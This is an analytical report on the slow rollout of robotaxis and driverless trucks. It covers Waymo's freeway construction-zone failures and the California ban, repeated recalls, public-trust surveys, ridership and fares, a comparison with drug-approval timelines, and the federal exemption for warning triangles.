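A car programmed to stop under uncertainty will rarely hit anything, but it may block a fire engine. Baron reported that robotaxis in San Francisco repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles, which angered the city's emergency officials and politicians. In August 2023, a week after the CPUC allowed companies to charge for driverless rides at all hours, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring its passenger. The DMV asked Cruise to scale back its operations, so the company was already under pressure before the October crash.

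Many Waymo cars stalled in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo said its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote assistants to confirm that the way was clear, and so many requests arrived at once that the responses were late. On an ordinary day, the same request would have delayed one car by a few seconds. Waymo's cars also disrupted traffic during the city's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, according to CBS News.

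California responded with new DMV rules in April 2026. Companies must answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds, and emergency officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Sierra Daily News reports that a company whose cars don't comply may have its permit restricted or suspended.

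These rules should work well for events that last for hours, such as a large fire or a parade, but they will help less when a fire engine has to get past a stalled car immediately. NHTSA's planned standards for driving behaviour might eventually cover such encounters.

Apart from the request to Cruise, the stalls led to few limits on service. Officials made the companies easier to reach and let the cars keep operating.

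### Waymo on freeways

Waymo's freeway service ran for about six months before its first interruption. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Elliot Slade, a passenger that week, said his car sped up among construction trucks while police chased it. A second video he posted showed remote staff stepping in before this happened, according to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026).

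Within days Waymo paused freeway rides in every city that had them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). In June it filed a recall that described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones. According to the filing, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, the software sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". A sudden stop or sharp merge at freeway speed is dangerous, so the software presumably rated driving on between the cones as less risky.

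On July 29, after a pause of about ten weeks, Waymo began to resume freeway service with updated software, starting in Phoenix. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic so that workers could clear debris. According to the patrol, several officers had to block it with their cars before it stayed behind them.

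The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on November 11. It said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman, linked the November failures to similar ones on May 18, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The DMV told CBS News that the new failures happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective measures.

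The order became public on November 17. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, so they stopped in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo stressed that the incidents on Highway 101 had caused no injuries or collisions.

The ban has no end date and was still in force when Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) appeared in late November. It does not affect Waymo's service on ordinary streets, but Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that trips across a large city may now take longer and cost more.

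### Repeated faults

Waymo issued at least three recalls between December 2025 and June 2026. In each case, its cars later did much the same thing again.

| Recall | Cars | Fault | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Passing stopped school buses | Austin's school district reported more cases |
| May 2026 | About 3,800 | Driving into flooded roads | A car stopped in floodwater in Atlanta later that month |
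| June 2026 | Nearly 3,900 | Entering freeway construction zones | Three cars entered one on November 5 |

The flood case is the least clear of the three, because Waymo may not have finished that repair when the car got stuck in Atlanta. Waymo paused its whole service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of the weather.

These faults matter more because the cars share software. Seven Waymo cars made the same mistake on one day in May, and three did in November. Uber's test Volvos also shared software, so any of them could have lost track of a pedestrian in the same way.

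A company can also correct every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers, but how well that works depends on the fault. Pony.ai could fix its 2021 rounding error by correcting one piece of code. Misreading a row of cones that closes a lane is harder to fix, because no single line of code makes that decision. The software has to infer the closure from many clues, and the cones may stand far apart or a truck may hide half of them. Engineers can make such a mistake less likely, but they can't easily show that they have removed it.

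The zero-crash formula gives a rough estimate of how long such proof could take. Suppose the DMV wanted 95 percent confidence that Waymo's cars enter fewer than one in 100,000 of the freeway closures they meet. The cars would have to pass about 300,000 closures in a row without entering one. Waymo says its cars pass construction zones of all kinds more than 10,000 times a day. If one in 50 of those were on a freeway, the test would take about four years, and longer if Waymo used only the few cars that carry safety drivers. Waymo will therefore have to rely mostly on simulation and staged closures, and the DMV will have to judge whether they are realistic enough.

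### How rare the situations were

Only the Cruise crash was clearly an edge case, though companies tend to use that term for all such failures. Very few drivers ever have another vehicle throw a pedestrian under their car. The other failures involved common situations, since school buses stop on every school day, road crews close freeway lanes on most nights, and city streets flood in heavy rain.

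A situation can be common in a city and still take up a tiny share of a car's driving. A school bus stops with its sign out for perhaps a minute at a time, a few hours a day, and most cars are elsewhere. Waymo's cars may have driven many thousands of miles for each stopped bus they met, so a test programme that only counts miles could easily miss a fault like this. Waymo would have seen from a list of what every learner driver must know that it had to test its cars thoroughly around school buses, and a staged test with a real bus costs little.

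The freeway closures are harder to excuse. Waymo had been planning for sixteen years to drive on freeways, and one of its engineering directors told reporters before the launch that construction could be different there, according to Baron. The company knew about the problem and evidently overestimated how well its software handled it.

### Suspensions and narrower permits

After each failure, authorities suspended the company involved or restricted where its cars could drive, but they did not stop the whole industry. Arizona took no action against Waymo after Uber's crash, and neither did California after Cruise's, although Waymo and Cruise both drove in San Francisco and the public could easily have confused them. These failures therefore caused long delays for the company at fault but little delay for its competitors, except perhaps through public opinion.

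Under the April 2026 rules, the DMV can now restrict a fleet to certain roads or conditions instead of fully suspending it. Without that option, the department might have had to choose in November between taking Waymo off every street in the state and leaving it on the freeways.

Federal regulators intervened less. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after 22 reports of Waymo cars crashing or possibly breaking traffic laws. Waymo kept carrying passengers during the investigation, which NHTSA closed after the company updated its software.

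The severity of the response depended on more than the harm. The woman under the Cruise car suffered terrible injuries, but the DMV also based its order on what the company said afterwards. Waymo's cars hurt nobody in the freeway closures, and it lost access to the freeways mainly because the failures came back after a repair. This seems sensible, because California grants permits largely on a company's own assurances, and a false account or a failed repair is better evidence of how reliable those assurances are than a single crash, even a bad one.

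Nobody knows whether the freeway ban will prevent injuries or cause a few. It could cause some if passengers switch to human drivers, who may crash more often than Waymo's cars. The evidence for this is good on city streets, but Waymo says it has driven too little on freeways to make a comparison there.

### The missing rates

A case report describes one failure in detail but does not show how often such failures happen. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, the October 2023 crash was the first in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian, in more than five million miles of driving. Human drivers would have injured one or two pedestrians over that distance at the benchmark rate for Waymo's areas. The crash that ended Cruise therefore does not by itself show that its cars hit pedestrians more often than people do. The evidence that Cruise drove worse than Waymo comes from Cruise's other crashes.

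Raw crash counts can mislead in the same way. Land Line reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to November 19, but Waymo also does most of the state's driverless driving. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars, while its crashes per million miles fell.

Waymo's figure of 10,000 construction zones a day is just as hard to use, because most of those zones were probably on city streets, where the cars drive slowly and a mistake matters less. If the cars passed about half a million zones between the start of April and the pause in May, a dozen or so incursions would be a failure rate of roughly one in 40,000, but the rate for freeway closures alone could be a hundred times higher.

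Waymo's 95 percent reduction in serious crashes does not reflect these cases either, because it covers only collisions on ordinary streets. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone even improves the published rate slightly, since it adds miles but no crashes. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still be unfit for a freeway with roadworks.

Waymo could probably count from its recordings how many freeway closures its cars have encountered and how many they have entered. The DMV should ask for both numbers before it lifts the ban.

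## Surveys, experiments and what riders do

Crashes such as Uber's and Cruise's could also have delayed robotaxis by frightening off customers. Edwin Olson, who helped build MIT's car for the Urban Challenge and now runs the driverless shuttle company May Mobility, thinks the public at first expected too much of the technology and now expects too little. "The technical reality got ahead of public sentiment," he said in Tech Brew's *Our self-driving future has yet to materialize. What's next for AV tech?* In polls, most Americans say they don't want to ride in a driverless car, which supports his view. Yet Waymo had waiting lists in San Francisco and Los Angeles until 2024, so a lack of willing passengers probably didn't hold it back.

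### Fear in the polls

Since 2016, AAA, the American Automobile Association, has asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. The table combines results reported in Automotive Fleet, Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018), Teslarati and Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride |
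|---|---|
| Early 2016 | About 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| January 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | About 60% |

AAA's samples are fairly small. It surveyed 1,010 people in 2024 (AAA, *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future*) and 888 in 2025, with a margin of error of 4.4 points (Kelley Blue Book). Chance alone could explain the fall between those two years, but not the 13-point rise from 2022 to 2023.

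Fear rose by ten points after Uber's fatal crash in March 2018. It did not rise after the Cruise crash in October 2023. AAA had announced its high 2023 figure seven months before that crash, and the January 2024 figure was slightly lower. Some respondents may have been thinking of ordinary cars with driver assistance. In the 2023 survey, 22 percent of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*.

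The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety runs a separate survey of about 2,000 drivers a year. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with the idea of a fully automated taxi over those six years, but more comfortable with a fully automated train. The survey question was about a Level 5 vehicle, which could drive anywhere at any time. No company offers one, and people might feel differently about a taxi limited to certain streets.

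### Riders and non-riders

Two large surveys from early 2026 asked people whether they had ever been in a driverless car. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 71 percent of adults said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in one (William Bishop, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, 2026). The other survey, described in Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car*, also asked about riding alone.

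| Survey | Adults surveyed | Have ridden | Answer | Riders | Non-riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 5,119 | 5% | Extremely or very comfortable | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala | 8,567 | 7% | Very or somewhat comfortable | 72% | 21% |

People who are comfortable with the idea of robotaxis are more likely to book a ride in the first place, so the gap between riders and non-riders would exist even if riding changed nobody's mind. Better evidence of the effect of riding comes from a 2026 poll by Cox Automotive, a car-market company, in which 83 percent of riders said that riding had improved their opinion of the cars (Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026)). Riders reported this change in themselves, so it does not depend on comparing them with other people. It is still weak evidence of how someone who refuses to get in would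 feel after a ride.

The Cox poll overstates how many Americans have used a robotaxi. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports that 18 percent say they have, which would be about 48 million adults. Even at 500,000 rides a week, a pace it reached only in March 2026, Waymo would need almost two years to give 48 million rides, and many of its customers ride repeatedly. Either the sample contained far too many riders or people counted other things, such as a friend's Tesla. Pew's 5 percent, or about 13 million people, is more believable but may also be too high.

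### How safe people say the cars must be

Some researchers expected people to reject driverless cars even after the cars became safer than human drivers. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu showed 499 residents of Tianjin, China, a series of death rates and asked how acceptable each one was, from "never accept" to "fully accept". Half judged the rates for human-driven cars and half for self-driving cars. Their answers suggested that, to be acceptable, self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars, with 75 to 80 percent fewer deaths, according to *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), a summary from the Society for Risk Analysis.

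The Tianjin respondents' answers are hard to take literally, because they imply that hardly anyone there should be willing to get into an ordinary car. The death rate that half of the respondents would accept from self-driving cars was 350 times lower than the actual rate on the world's roads. Even if people accepted four to five times as much risk from human drivers, the rate they accepted would still be at least 70 times below the actual one.

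Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, proposed that people demand such safe self-driving cars because they overrate their own driving. They asked Americans how much safer than the average human driver a self-driving Uber or Lyft would have to be for them to ride in it. Other participants answered the same question about a human driver whose safety the company had measured. Everyone answered on a slider from 0 (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100 (no accidents). Of the 873 people asked about a self-driving car, 11 percent said they would ride in one that was 10 percent safer than the average driver.

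The participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66 percent. To someone who believes this, a car with half as many accidents as the average driver would seem less safe than her own driving. In The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, Bonnefon describes an extreme case in which only 2 percent of drivers think they are below average, so only 2 percent want a car that is slightly better than average.

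Most drivers can be safer than average, because a drunk or reckless minority causes a large share of crashes. But 93 percent of the participants rated themselves at least 10 percent safer than average. For all of them to be right, the other 7 percent would have to crash about ten times as often as the average driver, which is hard to believe.

People who thought they drove more safely than a car were much less willing to ride in it, as the theory predicts. For a car 50 percent safer than average, their odds of accepting a ride were about a quarter of other people's. Part of this link could be an artefact, since someone who moves one slider far to the right may do the same with the next. In a second study, Shariff and colleagues asked for percentile ranks instead ("safer than 75 percent of drivers"), and the link was weaker. For a car safer than half of all drivers, people who rated themselves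 safer than the car had odds of accepting a little over half of other people's.

Participants in the first study were also more willing to ride with a human driver than with an equally safe machine when both were at least 75 percent safer than average, so overconfidence was not the only cause. A third study tested whether correcting people's opinion of their own driving would make them demand less of the machine, but the biases were hard to change.

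None of these participants had to give up anything, such as a taxi ride, by setting a high standard. Waymo had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the IIHS study (Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*), so its injury record now roughly meets the Tianjin standard for deaths. In October 2020 Waymo could not have proved even a 10 percent improvement, but people in Phoenix rode anyway.

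### Rides and fares

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 in March 2026, doubling every six or seven months on average. Supply limited the early growth. Nearly 300,000 people had joined Waymo's San Francisco waiting list by the time it was dropped in June 2024, according to the company. In AAA's survey earlier that year, two thirds of drivers said they were afraid of self-driving cars.

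Passengers have also been willing to pay extra. Obi, an app that compares taxi fares, collected prices in San Francisco in the spring of 2025 and found an average of $20.43 for Waymo, $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. By the end of the year, Waymo's premium over Uber had shrunk from about 31 percent to 13 percent. Obi recorded quoted prices rather than fares paid, and some customers were surely tourists who wanted to try it once. Still, a company with nervous customers would normally have to charge less than its rivals.

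Growth has recently become less steady. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, 50 percent more than a year earlier. But the weekly pace was only 8 percent above April's. Over the whole third quarter, rides fell 3 percent from the previous quarter, while the cars drove 18 percent more miles. The cars had no rider on board for 47.9 percent of those miles, up from 41.1 percent.

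The share of miles that Waymo's cars drive empty is a poor measure of distrust, because a shortage of willing riders is only one possible cause. Waymo may have added cars faster than it found customers at its current fares, moved cars to prepare for new areas, or distributed them poorly while freeway service was returning after the summer pause. The empty share had also been higher, at about 55 percent, before the service matured.

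Empty driving does cost Waymo money. Remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or about once every 200 miles, and Hubbard notes that the rate per mile stayed the same as the cars drove emptier. (This is much less often than every few miles, the guess that Brooks relied on, though the count may leave out help given to a moving car.)

### Why polls and ridership disagree

A robotaxi company needs only a small minority of the public as customers. If each customer rode once a week, 500,000 people, or about one American adult in 500, would account for all of Waymo's rides. The 7 percent who told Pew they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one amount to nearly 19 million adults, though most of them have never ridden and many live far from any service. Discomfort doesn't rule out a ride either, since three in five of Pew's riders did not describe themselves as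 extremely or very comfortable.

People in Los Angeles also distrust driverless cars, so living far from the service can't explain all of the distrust. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County in the spring of 2026, more than a year after Waymo opened to everyone in part of the county. Only 9 percent considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Five percent had used a driverless service in the past year, and 28 percent had used services such as Uber and Lyft.

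The same residents were more likely to call driverless cars safe from harassment or crime than to say so of rides with a driver. Among women, 21 percent said this of driverless cars and 13 percent of rides with a driver. A woman going home alone at night may prefer a robotaxi even if she thinks it slightly more likely to crash. And 5 percent of the county's adults is nearly 400,000 people, enough to keep a large fleet busy.

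### Opposition through politics

People who never ride in robotaxis can still vote, and their representatives can keep the cars out of a city. In a poll for Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which campaigns for stricter rules and so had an interest in the result, 81 percent of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars (*New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). But 61 percent said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns, which suggests that many prefer regulation to a ban. Three in four Americans also want communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport. Riding doesn't seem to weaken this wish, since Batur and Pendyala found that riders were as likely to share it as everyone else.

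Better crash statistics will not satisfy people who mainly object to the loss of jobs, since even a perfectly safe robotaxi replaces a driver. In a University of California San Diego study, 85 percent of 4,631 adults expected driverless cars to destroy jobs (KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles on safety* (2026)). The study came out in March 2026, but Newsmax's *Most Americans Don't Trust Driverless Cars* (2026) points out that the answers date from late 2021, when very few Americans could hail a robotaxi. Unions have since organised around the issue. In Boston, the Teamsters, who represent many professional drivers, formed a coalition against robotaxis with local groups in October 2025, according to Wilkins's *Self-Driving Taxis Poised for Vicious Backlash*.

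City officials probably delayed one important decision. The CPUC had planned to vote on fares for driverless rides in San Francisco on June 29, 2023. The city objected that the cars were getting in the way of firefighters and buses, and the commission postponed the vote to July 13 and then to August 10. Three days before the vote, it questioned the companies and the city's emergency services about these incidents. The postponements cost Waymo six weeks of fares.

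In New York, unions and drivers rallied against robotaxis, which may have helped defeat Governor Hochul's plan to allow them outside New York City. Waymo had not announced an opening date there, so nobody can say how many months it lost. In Washington, where the law still requires a safety driver, the delay may reach two years. Distrust, worry about drivers' jobs and the ordinary slowness of legislation probably all contributed, but the polls cannot show how much of the delay each caused.

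There is no sign that public distrust delayed the first public service in Phoenix. Arizona had invited the companies in, and Waymo chose to limit the number of driverless rides before it opened the service to the public. Waymo may have waited longer than it needed to because it feared how the public would react to a death, but only the company's internal records could show that.

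## Comparison with drug development and other machines

In Phoenix, Waymo decided for itself when it had tested enough. Drug companies can't, because in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve every new drug before anyone may sell it, and it bases its decision on trials in people. A drug takes about 14 years to get from the laboratory to the pharmacy, close to the 15 years for robotaxis. That similarity doesn't by itself show that any machine that can hurt people will have to wait about as long, or for the same reasons.

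### How long drugs take

Drug trials usually come in three phases. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, mainly to find a safe dose. Phase II tests whether it seems to work in perhaps a few hundred patients. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then sends the results to the FDA for review.

*Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) measured the time from first human trial to approval for 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. The median was 8.3 years. The fastest, the lung-cancer drug osimertinib, took 984 days, and some took more than 20 years.

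The FDA's review takes only about one of those years. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) measured development from the application to begin human trials. Drugs in none of the FDA's programmes for speeding up development took a median of 7.2 years to reach the application for approval and 8.3 years to reach approval. Drugs in at least one programme took medians of 6.0 and 7.0 years.

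The table gives two estimates for each stage. The first, by Paul and colleagues, appears in *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*. The second comes from a 2021 report by BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, on trials between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | Paul and colleagues | BIO |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 years | Not covered |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 1 year | Not covered |
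| Phase I | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
| Phase II | 2.5 years | 3.6 years |
| Phase III | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
| Review (to launch, for Paul and colleagues) | 1.5 years | 1.3 years |
| Total from the first human trial | 8 years | 10.5 years |

BIO's total is higher than the median Brown and colleagues found, probably in part because BIO's figure is an average, and a few drugs that take 20 years raise an average. Other countries have similar waits. In China, drugs approved in 2023 took an average of 7.2 years from permission for trials to permission for sale, according to *Current landscape of innovative drug development and regulatory support in China*.

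### Which dates to compare

Waymo's history contains several intervals that could match the drug figures, and they give very different answers.

| Interval | Drugs | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Whole process | About 14 years from the start of discovery | 15 years from the 2005 desert race |
| From the first tests that put people at risk | 8.3 years from the first human trial | About 11 years from the first road tests in 2009 |
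| From the first tests of a nearly finished product | 8.3 years from the first human trial | About 3 years from the driverless tests of late 2017 |
| Government approval | About 1 year | Under two weeks for a passenger licence in Arizona |

The third row best matches the testing lag. A drug that enters Phase I is already a finished molecule, but the cars Google put on the road in 2009 were far from finished, so the eleven years include a lot of the kind of development work that chemists do before the first trial. By late 2017 Waymo trusted its cars enough to take the driver out. It then needed three years to reach the public, while a typical drug needs more than eight.

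Both sets of figures leave out the failures. A drug entering Phase I had a 6.7 percent chance of reaching approval in 2023, according to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*. Most of the 50 companies that held California test permits in 2018 have never opened a driverless service. But the drug development time is the median of 405 successes, while the robotaxi time comes from Waymo alone, the first company to open such a service.

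The first products of a kind may take longer to develop than later ones. Elexacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug from Vertex Pharmaceuticals, went from first trial to approval in 1,043 days as part of a triple combination. It was the company's fourth approval for that disease, and Brown and colleagues note that each of the earlier products had been in trials for more than 2,000 days. Waymo's preparation time fell similarly, from four and a half years in Phoenix to one year in Denver.

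Robotaxis took less time than drugs to get from the first serious test to the first sale, but they are taking much longer to become available nationwide. A company may sell its drug anywhere in the country from the day it is approved, whereas Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas six years after opening in Phoenix.

### Why drug trials take longer

Testing can easily miss rare deaths in both fields. By the zero-crash formula, if none of a trial's 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, we can be 95 percent confident only that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. A drug that kills one patient in 20,000 has an 86 percent chance of causing no deaths in that trial, but would kill about 50 of its first million users. So drug regulators also allow drugs to be sold before anyone can rule out rare deaths, and rely on doctors' reports to find them afterwards.

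Drug trials mostly test whether the drug works. Robotaxis don't need a trial for that, because anyone can see whether a taxi has reached the airport. But a patient who gets better might have got better anyway, so researchers have to compare her with similar patients who didn't take the drug. Most drugs fail this test. In BIO's figures, only 29 percent of the drugs that entered Phase II went on to Phase III.

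The body also takes time to respond, and a bigger trial doesn't change that. For a fleet of cars, the length of the zero-crash test is

years = 3 / (r × N × m)

where r is the human death rate per mile, N is the number of cars and m is the number of miles each car drives in a year. A company that doubles its fleet halves the wait. For a drug, the length of a trial is closer to

years = time to recruit the patients + time to follow the last one

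Adding hospitals to a drug trial can shorten the time it takes to enroll patients, but not the time they must be followed. If a company wants to know whether a drug prevents broken bones over three years, it has to wait three years after the last patient joins.

This limit is stricter for some drugs than for others. Brown and colleagues found shorter times for antiviral drugs than for other classes, perhaps because the benefit shows up sooner or in fewer patients. In the extreme case, Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine went from first volunteer to emergency authorisation in about eight months of 2020. The companies could move this fast because they overlapped the phases, and because the pandemic quickly produced the 170 infections that their trial of more than 40,000 people needed to show that the vaccine worked. Some of the usual eight years therefore comes from running the phases one after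 another to save money, and has little to do with biology.

Car companies could not make full use of their advantage either, because miles add up quickly only for a company that has a large fleet and is willing to run it without drivers. In 2022, two years after it opened in Phoenix, Waymo drove only about half a million driverless miles.

Another difference is that a drug doesn't change during its trials, so every patient adds to the evidence about the same molecule. A car company keeps changing its software and has to argue that miles driven on the old version count as evidence about the new one. But it can also fix the problems it finds. If a drug turns out to damage the liver halfway through Phase III, its developer can't remove that effect and has to start again with another molecule.

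People count development years differently for drugs and self-driving cars. When a drug fails, its years drop out of the statistics and the count for its successor starts from zero. Google's 2009 cars and Waymo's 2020 minivans are counted as one continuous effort, although the company replaced nearly all the hardware and software in between. By the same method, the count for Vertex's cystic fibrosis drugs would run from the first trial of its first drug to the approval of its fourth.

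A drug company also has little to sell until its drug is approved, and can then sell it nationwide. Brown and colleagues estimate the cost of waiting from the price of a voucher that gets a drug a faster review. Companies have paid $100 million or more for a voucher that saves about 120 days, so each day of delay costs them nearly $1 million. A robotaxi company can open in one suburb and charge fares there while it waits for permission elsewhere. Waymo's fares can't have covered much of its costs, but it kept testing while it waited.

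One argument for stricter rules for cars than for drugs is that people in a drug trial have agreed to take part and may benefit from the drug, while a pedestrian in Tempe has not agreed to be part of a road test. American law is stricter about drugs, mostly for historical reasons. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress began to require proof that drugs work. No scandal over cars has led Congress to require approval before they are sold.

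### Dividing up the fifteen years

In the figures from Paul and colleagues, a drug spends about 60 percent of its development time, 8 of 13.5 years, in human trials and review. That slightly overstates the testing lag, since companies also use early trials for development, to find the right dose. The testing share seems much smaller for robotaxis. The table divides the time between the desert race of October 2005 and the Phoenix opening of October 2020. The upper ends of its ranges can't all be right at once.

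| Cause | Plausible range | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 9 to 13.5 years | 11 years |
| Validation (showing that the car is safe enough) | 1 to 5 years | 3 years |
| Permits | 0 to 6 months | Almost nothing |
| Public trust | 0 to 1 year | 6 months |
| Money | 0 to 1 year | 6 months |

Nearly all of the first ten years counts as development. Until about 2012, no software could recognise pedestrians well enough for city driving, and for the next three years Google's cars still drove with people ready to take over. The engineers were surely also collecting evidence of safety, but the car was not yet in its final form.

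The period from Steve Mahan's ride in October 2015 to the summer of 2019 is the hardest to divide between development and validation. The best guess is a roughly even split, but the only good evidence for it is that Waymo was plainly both rebuilding the car and testing it. The final fifteen months count almost entirely as validation, including the time lost to the pandemic.

The permits row is the most reliable, because Arizona's requirements are public and were light, but the time spent on permits varies by place. For paid driverless rides in San Francisco, permits account for perhaps 8 to 16 months out of nearly 18 years, or 4 to 7 percent. In Washington, the law may have caused all of the recent delay.

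The six months attributed to trust are a guess at how much longer Waymo tested because it feared the public's reaction to a death. The six months attributed to money reflect the gap of more than a year between the Urban Challenge and Google's project, when nobody was funding a robotaxi on the scale Google later did. But an earlier start might have gained little, since deep learning was not ready.

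After 2009, a lack of money did not hold back the leading company, but funding did determine which companies kept developing self-driving vehicles. *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024) cites an estimate that companies had invested at least $160 billion in the technology by late 2022. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020, Lyft closed its project in 2021, and Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022.

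The table may hide some of the law's effect on the delay. A company that tests for two extra years because it fears lawsuits may have every permit it needs, and those years would appear under validation. Rinehart thinks people have exaggerated the legal problem, because product liability law coped well with earlier features such as cruise control. Rinehart seems right about how courts would treat a crash, but a company might still fear being sued. The effect of that fear is probably modest, because Waymo would have had strong reasons to avoid killing anyone even without legal liability. Uber stopped its tests nationwide within a day of the Tempe crash, long before any court had ruled on it.

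### Driverless trucks

If development was the main obstacle for robotaxis, driverless trucks should have taken less time to get from demonstration to launch, because they could start with deep learning, good lasers and engineers who had already built robotaxis. In October 2016 Otto, a company that Uber had just bought, sent a truck full of beer 120 miles down a Colorado motorway while its driver sat in the sleeping compartment. In May 2025 Aurora, whose chief executive is Chris Urmson, announced a driverless freight service between Dallas and Houston. The gap was eight and a half years, a little over half the figure for cars.

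Urmson's later forecast was much more accurate than the one about his son's driving licence. Aurora planned to launch by the end of 2024 (Aurora, 2022) and launched about four months late.

Texas did not require a permit, but one federal rule looked like a serious obstacle. When a truck stops on a highway, its driver has ten minutes to put out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles, with one about 10 feet from the truck and one about 100 feet away in each direction. A truck with no one aboard can't do this. The companies wanted to use flashing beacons on the cab instead, but they needed the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) to agree.

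| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Waymo and Aurora ask for an exemption |
| December 2024 | FMCSA refuses |
| Early 2025 | Aurora sues |
| May 2025 | Aurora launches in Texas |
| October 2025 | FMCSA grants a three-month waiver, which it later extends, and Aurora drops the suit |
| April 2026 | Aurora asks for a five-year exemption |
| October 7, 2026 | FMCSA grants the exemption, which any Level 4 truck company can use until 2031 |

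The answer about a rule on reflective triangles therefore took more than three years, far longer than any state took to approve Waymo's cars. FMCSA refused at first because the companies had not given it enough data, according to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*. It also said the plan "lacks necessary monitoring controls to ensure highway safety", as Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) reports.

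By 2026 FMCSA had reversed the burden of proof. In 2024 it had treated a lack of data as a reason to refuse an exemption. Truckers objected to the new exemption, saying that a beacon is useless if the truck has rolled onto its side or lost power. FMCSA replied that drivers sometimes misplace triangles or are too badly hurt to put them out, and that it had no data suggesting beacons fail more often. The exemption does at least add some monitoring, since companies must notify the agency before using it and report any crash that happens while the beacons are on or should be (Hayek, 2026).

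Still, the rule does not seem to have delayed the launch by much, if at all. Aurora started its service five months after the refusal and five months before the first waiver. A company with a few trucks on one road can keep people nearby to put out triangles. At 60 mph, a crew can reach a truck up to 10 miles away in either direction within the ten minutes allowed, so about a dozen crews could cover the 240 miles between Dallas and Houston. But the rule would have stopped the service from growing. Aurora's route from Fort Worth to Phoenix is more than 1,000 miles long and would need about 50 crews at all hours, which would defeat the purpose of removing the driver.

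But growth was slow even after the waiver had removed that obstacle. Aurora had 10 driverless trucks in December 2025, then cut the number early in 2026 while it checked new routes and prepared new hardware, as Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) explains. In October 2026 it had about 20, according to Hayek. (Land Line gives a fleet of 109 in April, which probably includes trucks with people at the wheel.)

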